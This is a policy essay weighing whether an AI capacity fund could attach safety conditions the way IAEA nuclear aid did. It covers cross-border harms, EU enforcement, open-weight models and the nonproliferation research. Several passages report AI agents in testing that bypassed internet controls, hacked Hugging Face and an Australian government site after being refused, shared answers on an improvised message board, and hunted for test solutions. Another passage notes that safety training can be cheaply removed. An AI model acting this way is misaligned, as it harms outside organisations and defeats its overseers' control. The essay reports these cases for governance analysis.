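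The fund could reduce the conflict by accepting only cash from companies, giving them no say over how it is spent, and keeping donors off the panels that choose systems and set tests. It could also publish every test result, including failures. Refusing company money would reduce the conflict further, but a voluntary fund seeking $3 billion may not be able to afford to.

### Harm that begins in another country

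A radiotherapy source mostly endangers the people near it, so the danger usually falls within the jurisdiction of the hospital's regulator. In 1983, however, scrap dealers in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, unknowingly sold a radiotherapy machine's cobalt source to be melted down, and contaminated steel reached the United States. Three years later, the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe. In both cases, physical material crossed borders and instruments detected it.

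An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using software and often the internet. It can cause harm in a country where nobody has bought, licensed or heard of it, as several did in 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best documented case. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents stuck on hard test problems had searched other people's computers for the answers, and they shared what they found through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on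 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. A regulator in another country could hardly have caught a warning that the company running the agents missed for weeks.

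The second case involved a government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into the systems behind a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been refused some information and found a way in without being asked to look for one. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Officials closed the site and moved the data to more secure systems.

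Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health website on 18 July, while Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, dates the intrusion to June. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 54 days after the intrusion, in an email to a department's generic address. Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI twelve days after that, and only then was the government confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.

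OpenAI caused only part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show hold-ups in Canberra after the notice arrived. Still, Albanese could raise the matter with Sam Altman by telephone, and OpenAI then apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A government with a small market and no cyber security agency would probably have received little more than the emailed notice.

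When an AI agent misbehaves, some countries may never learn which company to contact. In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) report on an investigation by Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems. Transluce found that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found agents misbehaving on other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI. Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, have said their models hacked real systems during testing.

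A safety condition like the IAEA's, attached to AI grants, would cover only the systems a ministry runs with the fund's money, and it would not have applied to any of these incidents. The Australian government has since announced plans to create a regulator and require AI companies themselves to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). The reporting duty is still a plan. The official review asked officials to consider reporting rules with time limits but set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

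A fund could pay for cyber defence. Australia advises its own agencies that they can protect themselves without the most advanced AI models. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes the advice and names Claude Mythos as the kind of product they can do without. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* attributes much of the added risk to old systems and to weaknesses that agencies already know about. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the Medicare site's protection to a fence that was not particularly high. Better protection requires trained staff and up-to-date software, which are ordinary purchases for a development fund.

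### Private companies sell reactors too

Private ownership does not necessarily ruin the comparison by itself, since private companies have sold nuclear equipment for decades. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors, and Westinghouse and General Electric later built them around the world. The US government remained involved in every sale. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to export a reactor, and the US government must first have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. Other US rules control the transfer of nuclear know-how, so the law covers more than physical goods.

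States could treat AI companies the same way. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced private models, but it dropped the rule that May. The rule showed that a government can write a licensing system for models, though it would have covered copies of the weights and not ordinary use over the internet.

*The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) rejects the IAEA as a model and favors something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires private companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Aviation is another example, with private firms building aircraft and public authorities certifying them.

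The better objection is that an AI company keeps possession of what it sells and can change it after the sale. A reactor builder hands over a machine that the buyer's regulator can inspect for as long as it runs. The buyer may depend on the builder for fuel and spare parts, but the builder can't alter the reactor remotely. With AI, power over the company therefore matters more than power over the user, and some states have more of that power than others. A government can compel a firm that has its offices in the country or badly wants customers there. The countries that the Global Fund for AI would serve first have neither the offices nor a market that these firms badly want.

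### Europe's powers over AI companies

The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, so it is a useful test of whether a customer can compel a foreign supplier. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

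The Commission began using these powers within three months. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls these requests the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

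Regulators may run into a gap in the law, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing, before anyone had put them on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act applies in this way. If the lawyers are right, even the strongest regulator outside the United States and China has limited power over the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face.

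For a country such as The Gambia, the benefits are mostly indirect. A company that makes its model safer to satisfy EU regulators will probably sell the same model elsewhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. But it doesn't have to, and an order to withdraw a model from the EU would not stop the company from selling it in The Gambia. Information might reach other countries more reliably, because the Act lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. Small drug regulators already rely on the assessments of larger ones rather than repeat every trial, and a small AI regulator could do the same. It would need staff who can read an evaluation and judge whether the findings hold for local languages and uses, and a capacity fund could train them.

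### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

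OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators such as METR can see things that no ministry could, including models that the companies haven't released. This access matters because the danger in the Hugging Face incident came from an unreleased model. But comparing these evaluators to bank examiners overstates their authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR's access depends on the companies' agreement, whereas the IAEA's right to send inspectors to an Agency project comes from a treaty.

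A country with no frontier firm can read the published reports for free but has no say in what the evaluators examine. They will probably look for dangers that worry the companies and their home governments, such as agents escaping control, before they check whether a model gives sound farming advice in Wolof. If the companies agreed, a fund could pay to add such tests, or send a few regulators from recipient countries to work with the evaluators for several months, much as an IAEA fellow works in a foreign hospital.

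### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

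The testing promise does little for a small country, since the signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. Shared alerts could help a great deal if they reached governments that had not signed. A health ministry that is warned promptly can close a website, change its passwords and check what an agent accessed, even if it has no power over the company responsible.

Under the IAEA's 1960 rules, the recipient had to report a major incident to the Agency within 48 hours, because the recipient was running the equipment. A company runs its own AI agents, so the duty to warn whichever country an agent had entered would have to fall on the company or its home government. The Paris Call comes closest to creating that duty, but a company could take as long as OpenAI took to tell Australia without missing any deadline in it.

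## Can a fund impose safety conditions when the software can be downloaded?

A poor country can't easily get a radiotherapy machine without the IAEA, but its health ministry may be able to download an AI model in an afternoon. If a fund offers the ministry that model on condition that it runs safety tests first, the ministry can skip the tests and download it anyway.

A funder can enforce a safety condition only if it can withhold something that the recipient wants and can't get as cheaply elsewhere. A fund for AI capacity would supply more than models, so whether it can enforce conditions depends on the item it is supplying.

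### When a recipient accepts a condition

Let V be the value of the aid to the recipient, c the cost of meeting the condition, and A the value of the best alternative that comes without the condition. The cost includes staff time, fees and delay. The recipient accepts if

V − c ≥ A

Suppose, for example, that the aid is worth 10 to the recipient and the condition reduces that value by 3, leaving 7. The recipient accepts if its best alternative is worth 2, but refuses if the alternative is worth 8, even though the aid without the condition would be worth more.

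The largest burden a fund's conditions can place on the recipient is therefore V − A, which is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. A larger grant doesn't raise this limit if the extra money buys something the recipient could get for free. Suppose the aid consists of a model worth 6 and engineers worth 4. If the ministry can download the same model and use it without the engineers, A is 6 and the fund can impose a burden of up to 4. If the model is useless to the ministry without the engineers, A is 0 and the limit rises to 10.

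The ministry faces a similar choice after the aid starts to arrive. If the fund has delivered everything except maintenance worth 1 a year, and the tests cost 2 a year, the ministry gains by dropping the tests and keeping what it has. A fund that pays in stages avoids this problem as long as the remaining payments are worth more than the remaining tests cost. The performance-based grants that Guterres suggested would work this way.

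### When the recipient wants the safety help

So far the condition has been nothing but a cost. But a test can show a ministry that a model misreads chest X-rays before a patient suffers for it, and many ministries would be glad to have someone run it. Let s be the value the recipient puts on safety help that comes with the aid. It now accepts if

V + s − c ≥ A

If the alternative is still worth 8, safety help worth 2 raises the value of accepting from 7 to 9, so the recipient takes the offer it refused before. The fund would get the same result by paying for most of the testing, which would cut the condition's cost to the recipient from 3 to 1.

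If the safety help is worth 4, it outweighs the burden of the condition. The ministry would then accept the tests for the help alone, even if it had downloaded its model elsewhere, and the fund wouldn't need to withhold anything.

The help adds to the fund's leverage only if the ministry can't get it elsewhere. If the fund publishes its test questions, a ministry that refuses the grant can use them too. The fund may still be right to publish them, since the purpose is safe use rather than leverage. A harder problem is that s measures what the help is worth to the government, not to the public. A minister who wants to launch a medical chatbot before an election may put little value on a test that delays it, though patients would value it highly.

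### Open-weight models in late 2026

Developers released three large open-weight models within about five weeks. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October. The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

Kimi is the closest of the three to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The software developer Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had ever scored so well relative to the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) quotes a score of 47 in early December. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports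 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. Amazon, a competitor, reports nearly the same result.

How much a ministry loses by using an open model depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published these scores with Ergo's release:

| Model | Weights | Software engineering (DeepSWE) | Professional work (GDPval-AA) | Very long tasks (Amazon's own test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
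| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 89.0 | 13.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 86.2 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 84.4 | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 87.5 | 44.9 |

On professional work, all six models score within seven points of each other, and a closed model scores lowest. On very long tasks, the best closed model scores more than three times as high as the best open one. A ministry would therefore lose little by downloading Kimi to sort letters or summarise clinical guidelines, but a great deal by using it as an agent to rebuild its payroll system. Offering a subscription to a closed model would give a funder some leverage over the payroll project.

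That leverage may not last. The previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 7.3 and 5.7 on the same long tasks, well below Ergo's score.

Downloading these models is easier than running them. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) built for data centres. Mistral Large 4 needs similar equipment. But developers also publish much smaller models that run on ordinary servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers these one of the main ways for countries without GPUs to gain AI capacity, because somebody else has already paid for the training. With these models, almost any ministry that has a server and someone to maintain it has a usable alternative.

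### What Ergo's licence can enforce

Amazon attached safety conditions to Ergo while making the model available to everyone. The licence requires anyone who uses it for consequential decisions in medicine, credit, employment or law to provide human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it. It also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's protections. A fund might well ask a ministry to meet the same conditions.

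By the day after the release, altered copies that bypassed the protections were circulating on Hugging Face, where Amazon had published the weights, according to KIberblick. Anyone who uses these copies breaks the licence, but to enforce it Amazon would have to find them and sue, and the licence doesn't specify which country's law would apply or which country's courts would hear the case. A government ministry would probably respect the terms because it has a reputation to protect and can be sued, but the terms do much less to restrain someone who never meant to follow them.

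Removing a model's protections takes little skill or money. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples and less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and, through the developer's paid customization service, to a closed one. A fund that tests a model and then hands over the weights can't assume that the protections it tested will remain.

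Developers make most decisions about an open model's safety before releasing it. Moonshot AI removed data on hacking before it released Kimi's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That decision affects everyone who downloads the model, whether or not they take money from a fund. Mistral found that its Large 4 model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. A fund could prefer models whose developers take such steps, but it couldn't stop a ministry from choosing another.

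One advantage of open weights is that the file on a hospital's server stays the same until someone changes it, so a regulator can test it and later confirm that the hospital is still running the same version. But improvements don't arrive automatically either. Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and plans to strengthen the model's protections over the coming months. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) points out that organisations running their own copy will get those changes only if they install the new versions.

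### Learning from a model's answers

Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights can't be downloaded, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model rarely matches the stronger one at everything, but it can come close on a narrow task such as answering farmers' questions about crop disease.

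If a fund refused to pay for a closed model, a ministry could use an open model trained on the closed model's outputs. This kind of training, called distillation, can also make temporary aid permanent. Suppose a fund pays for a year's access to a closed model, and an agriculture ministry uses it to write 50,000 answers in Hausa. The ministry could train a small model on those answers and keep it after the subscription ended. That might be good for farmers, but the fund would have no way to withdraw the small model. The small model would also need its own tests, because the original model's results wouldn't reveal errors introduced in training the small one.

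Contracts can prohibit distillation, but Ergo's licence has no rule on whether people may train other models on its outputs. Gomes also lists technical defences, including watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, and secure hardware for the weights. Secure hardware can stop someone from copying the weights, but distillation needs only the model's answers, which a useful model still has to provide. A watermark may help to trace a copy afterwards, though skilled attackers can often get around it.

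### Is AI too intangible to control?

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials leave distinctive traces, so inspectors can find tiny amounts during a routine visit. Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that AI has no such bottleneck. They accept that training a model can take a supercomputer, but they think the resulting software, which is made for mass use, would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more of it becomes open source.

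*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, whose members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons. A cartel can enforce such conditions only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Restrictions delay the spread of the technology but don't stop it, and they encourage buyers to look for substitutes.

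Horowitz and Kahn add that the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. This is probably their most damaging point for a safety condition on aid, because a ministry denied the best model can use the second best and lose very little.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted July 2025), the Cambridge researcher Belfield replies that training a model is a tangible process, even though the trained model may be intangible. He calculated that if the trend in computing use continued, a single frontier model could take 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity. Governments could monitor a project of that size much as they monitor uranium enrichment.

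Belfield also argues that AI has fewer suppliers than nuclear technology. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. He proposes that chip-making countries sell chips in large quantities only to states that meet the standards of an international AI agency. Stockpiling wouldn't help a state for long, because chips go out of date within a few years, so a frontier developer has to keep buying them.

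Mistral Large 4 is evidence for both sides. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, while KIberblick gives the number as 3,800. Either number means a large, expensive installation that a government could easily find. But eight GPUs are enough to run a copy. Belfield's controls would apply to the training, but he deliberately excludes small-scale computing, so his proposal would not stop a ministry from using the weights once they are online.

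Belfield has the better argument about controlling who builds frontier models, provided that more computing power keeps producing better models. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training across many sites. Horowitz and Kahn are closer to the truth about aid, because the first countries a fund would help want to run and adapt models that others have trained. Training, the tangible part of the work, is over before these countries get involved.

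### Moving the checks into the hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, agrees that restrictions on copying will fail. He compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s because people could copy the code. He mainly argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to use them where nobody can see.

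His evidence for this claim is suggestive but indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade controls but not that the world became less safe as a result. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is closer to a ministry's situation, because a clerk can paste a patient's letter into a free chatbot if a grant condition delays the official system.

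Gomes would let model weights circulate and build the checks into chips instead. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and periodically confirm that they still followed the rules. A chip that failed to confirm this would lose some functions but keep working. He wants development banks or AI funds to pay for trials in health, farming and education, with regional bodies such as the African Union verifying the results.

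A fund that bought such chips could enforce a condition after delivery, but the technology is not ready. Most secure computing still runs on ordinary processors, which are on average about 12 times slower than GPUs in the tests Gomes cites. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. Governments may also dislike hospital computers that outsiders can slow down, which makes the aid less attractive. Gomes would require several parties to approve any such action. Even then, the fund could use the hardware to confirm which model a hospital was running, but not whether the model recommended the right dose of a malaria drug.

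### What a fund can still withhold

A fund can withhold chips, cloud credit, staff and maintenance, but not published weights, research papers, free courses or skills it has already taught. Some of the things it can withhold give it much more leverage than others.

Chips are scarce in the countries the fund would serve. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. A server that can run Ergo costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a fund can reasonably ask for a testing plan before shipping one. The fund has less leverage once the server is installed. It could keep legal ownership and threaten to take the server back, but the threat would be hard to believe if a hospital depended on the server, because patients would suffer.

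A fund can easily stop cloud credit, which pays for the use of computers in someone else's data centre, but light use is so cheap that stopping the credit may not matter. Amazon charges $1 for every million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a customer sends to Ergo and $3 for every million it produces. A ministry that processed 100,000 letters a month, each with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out, would pay about $190 a month, less than many safety tests would cost. Credit gives a fund leverage only when the bill is large, as it would be for a national service or for training a model in a local language.

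Rules on where data may go can make the fund's hardware more valuable. KIberblick notes that customers in Frankfurt or Zurich can get Ergo from Amazon's cloud only through a system that may send their requests to data centres anywhere in the world. If a country requires health records to stay within its borders, its ministry can't process them through such a service and needs its own server.

Providing staff is probably the fund's strongest way to enforce safety conditions where specialists are scarce. A hospital that can download a model still needs an engineer to install it, connect it to hospital records and notice when it starts giving bad answers. The fund can send an engineer for a year and renew the post if the hospital keeps testing the model. The programme aims to teach local staff to do this job, so the fund's leverage will shrink as they learn.

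Maintenance gives the fund something it can withhold each year. It also improves safety directly, because someone has to replace failed parts, install Mistral's improved protections and repeat the tests afterwards. A hospital that wants this service has a continuing reason to report failures. But a condition tied to maintenance covers only the system the fund maintains, and another hospital can still run an altered copy of Ergo.

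### How much the IAEA could withhold

The IAEA doesn't fully control what it supplies either. Much of its technical cooperation transfers knowledge, and a country with enough money can buy radiation equipment commercially. Private hospitals routinely do so, and many buy linear accelerators, which use electricity to produce a treatment beam and contain no radioactive source.

Knowledge is still easier to withhold than it seems, at least before anyone has taught it. A medical physicist can read the textbooks anywhere, but months of supervised practice in a radiotherapy department are hard to get without a sponsor. A placement with a team that tests AI models would also be hard to get without one.

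A country that could afford to buy its own cobalt source should still face similar safety checks from the exporting government. In the invented example, suppose the commercial source is worth 8, but the exporter also expects a working regulator, which costs 3. Buying the source is then worth 5. The IAEA's offer is worth 7 after the same cost, so the country accepts it.

The comparison with AI therefore depends less on whether the technology is physical than on whether recipients can get it elsewhere without similar conditions. A ministry can download Kimi without anyone checking whether the country has a regulator. Cloud companies could ask every hospital that rents computing power for the test results a fund would require, which would give hospitals less reason to refuse the fund's condition. That would work only until another company or government offered computing power without asking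 for the results.

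## Is there an AI equivalent of the bargain behind nuclear assistance?

Nuclear assistance was part of a political exchange. States that promised not to build nuclear weapons could expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and states that already had the weapons could expect fewer others to acquire them. The Global Fund for AI is not part of such an exchange. The countries it would help first have no frontier models to give up, so donors would need another reason to pay.

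### From Eisenhower's speech to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) quotes his hope that the contributing powers would serve "the needs rather than the fears of mankind". The agency, the IAEA, opened four years later. A state that took its help promised not to use that help for military purposes, but it could still try to build a bomb by other means.

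The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much more. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy peacefully and commits other parties to help them if they can, with special attention to developing regions. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

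The IAEA's aid programme is older than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Agency never made membership of the treaty a condition of receiving aid. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, found that India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, received about $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. Pakistan alone received $17.3 million, more than Iran, Cuba, Sudan or Syria, even though it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. IAEA officials told the auditors that the Agency's Statute doesn't require recipients to belong to the treaty.

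A country could therefore get a radiotherapy unit, and accept the safety standards that came with it, without renouncing anything. This means an AI fund could attach a safety condition to its grants without a treaty.

The treaty gave donors a reason to keep paying for the programme. State Department officials told GAO that the United States paid its full share because this maintained international support for the IAEA, including its safeguards. In effect, the United States was paying for cancer clinics and pest control partly so that other governments would keep accepting inspectors. An AI fund has no inspectors for governments to accept, so its donors would not have this reason to pay.

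### Where nuclear exporters drew the line

The exchange made sense only if a supplier could help with peaceful uses without also helping with weapons. Most technical cooperation allows this because it doesn't produce the material needed for a nuclear bomb. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Radiotherapy units and laboratories that sterilise fruit flies produce neither.

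Enrichment is much harder to separate from weapons. Centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make bomb material if the operator keeps enriching the uranium. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, has the same problem.

In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Until then, according to the National Research Council, governments had assumed that they could safely share civilian fuel technology. Exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales.

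Fifty years after Eisenhower's speech, even these exporters, who knew which technologies were dangerous, still disagreed about who should have them. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked them to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that didn't already have it, but the proposal failed to win consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The Obama administration then tried to write similar limits into some of its own agreements with individual countries.

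### Did peaceful assistance spread weapons?

Political scientists have tested whether the separation worked, and they disagree. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that it didn't. He compiled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state offered another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Using statistical analysis, he found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Brief case studies of India and Pakistan supported these findings.

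Fuhrmann found a proliferation risk even in help that looks harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor. Trained people and working equipment make a weapons programme cheaper for a government that later feels threatened, because it has less to build. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

The number of agreements is only a rough measure of what one country gave another. It is also hard to tell whether assistance leads governments to seek a bomb, since a government that already wants one has good reason to ask for training.

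Four scholars replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal, in an exchange published as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's book from that year, *Exporting the Bomb*, links proliferation to a much narrower category that he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers help with weapons themselves, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. On this view, a supplier can still safely provide a great deal of help if it avoids these three kinds.

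The closest study to the subject of safety-conditioned aid is Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's from 2014, which examined IAEA technical cooperation instead of agreements between pairs of states. They found a link between weapons programmes and IAEA aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes the steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use. This result is uncomfortable for the Agency, because its aid programme was supposed to reward restraint. But the link concerns fuel-cycle aid, and gives no reason to suspect aid for medical uses such as cancer treatment.

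Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), tested a different claim, that countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. He counted 28 countries that had a power reactor working or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them from 1954 onwards, ten had a power programme at some stage of the pursuit, but only five had one beforehand. Only Argentina had a reactor running when it began, and historians dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Miller also compared countries with and without power programmes year by year, and found no significant difference in how likely they were to start pursuing weapons.

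Miller accepts that nuclear power programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also bring scrutiny and dependence on imports. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies closely watch a country that is building reactors, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. The country also comes to rely on foreign suppliers, so a government caught building a bomb risks losing the fuel for its power stations. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

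Iraq, by contrast, acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and it had no power programme to attract attention. The CIA reported in 1983 that it could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq, and thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon.

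Miller's findings and Fuhrmann's can both be true. A power station keeps its owner dependent on foreign fuel for decades, whereas a trained scientist needs nothing more from the country that taught her. India's 1974 bomb came from a research reactor, not a power station. The evidence against aid is therefore strongest for fuel technology, and weaker but still troubling for general nuclear training. Miller thinks suppliers kept power programmes mostly peaceful because they worried about proliferation from the start and built controls to prevent it. If he is right, governments had to create and maintain part of the separation between peaceful and military uses.

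### What the auditors found

GAO looked at individual projects instead of national averages. After an earlier audit in 1997, the United States began asking its national laboratories to check proposed IAEA projects for proliferation risks. Between 1998 and 2006, the laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals and flagged 43, or just under 3%. The IAEA approved 34 of those.

The low rate of warnings offers little reassurance, because the reviewers had only a project title for 1,519 of the proposals, or 97%. The State Department could document its response to a warning in only one case. GAO also wanted to examine the IAEA's own checks, but the Agency restricted its access. State Department officials argued that nobody had shown that any project in Iran, Cuba, Sudan or Syria had contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be sure.

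The IAEA refused some requests. In 2006 it declined to help Iran with a heavy water reactor at Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but it could also have produced plutonium for weapons. Other cases were less clear. The IAEA ran three projects supporting Iran's power station at Bushehr, although the State Department thought Nuclear Suppliers Group members would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly. In 2008 the Board of Governors approved a study of nuclear power for Syria while the Agency was still investigating claims that Syria had built a secret reactor. The United States let the project proceed after assurances that the IAEA would monitor it closely.

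The IAEA's Board found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but the Agency did not restrict projects there until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted. IAEA staff said they had no power to restrict a country's aid on their own.

Training had the weakest checks. The programme gave about 1,600 people a year fellowships abroad, and the IAEA didn't systematically check whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work. It's hard to see how it could have, since a fellow may change jobs many times. AI capacity funding would consist largely of training and software, so most of it would resemble the fellowships more than the Arak reactor.

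### One model, many uses

A general-purpose model learns from a wide range of text and code, and its developer can't easily limit what it learns to one subject. If an agriculture ministry installs Kimi K3.1 Pro to answer questions about cassava, it also has a model that can program well. Staff can switch from one use to the other by typing a different request, without rebuilding anything.

Sometimes legitimate and malicious users even make the same request. A hospital's engineer might ask a model to find security flaws in the patient records system so she can fix them, and a thief might ask for the same list to steal the records. An observer who saw only the question and answer could not tell which of them was asking.

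Developers try to separate beneficial uses from harmful ones by training models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo that training. Gomes concludes that the power of open-weight models to reduce inequality between countries cannot be separated from their security risks.

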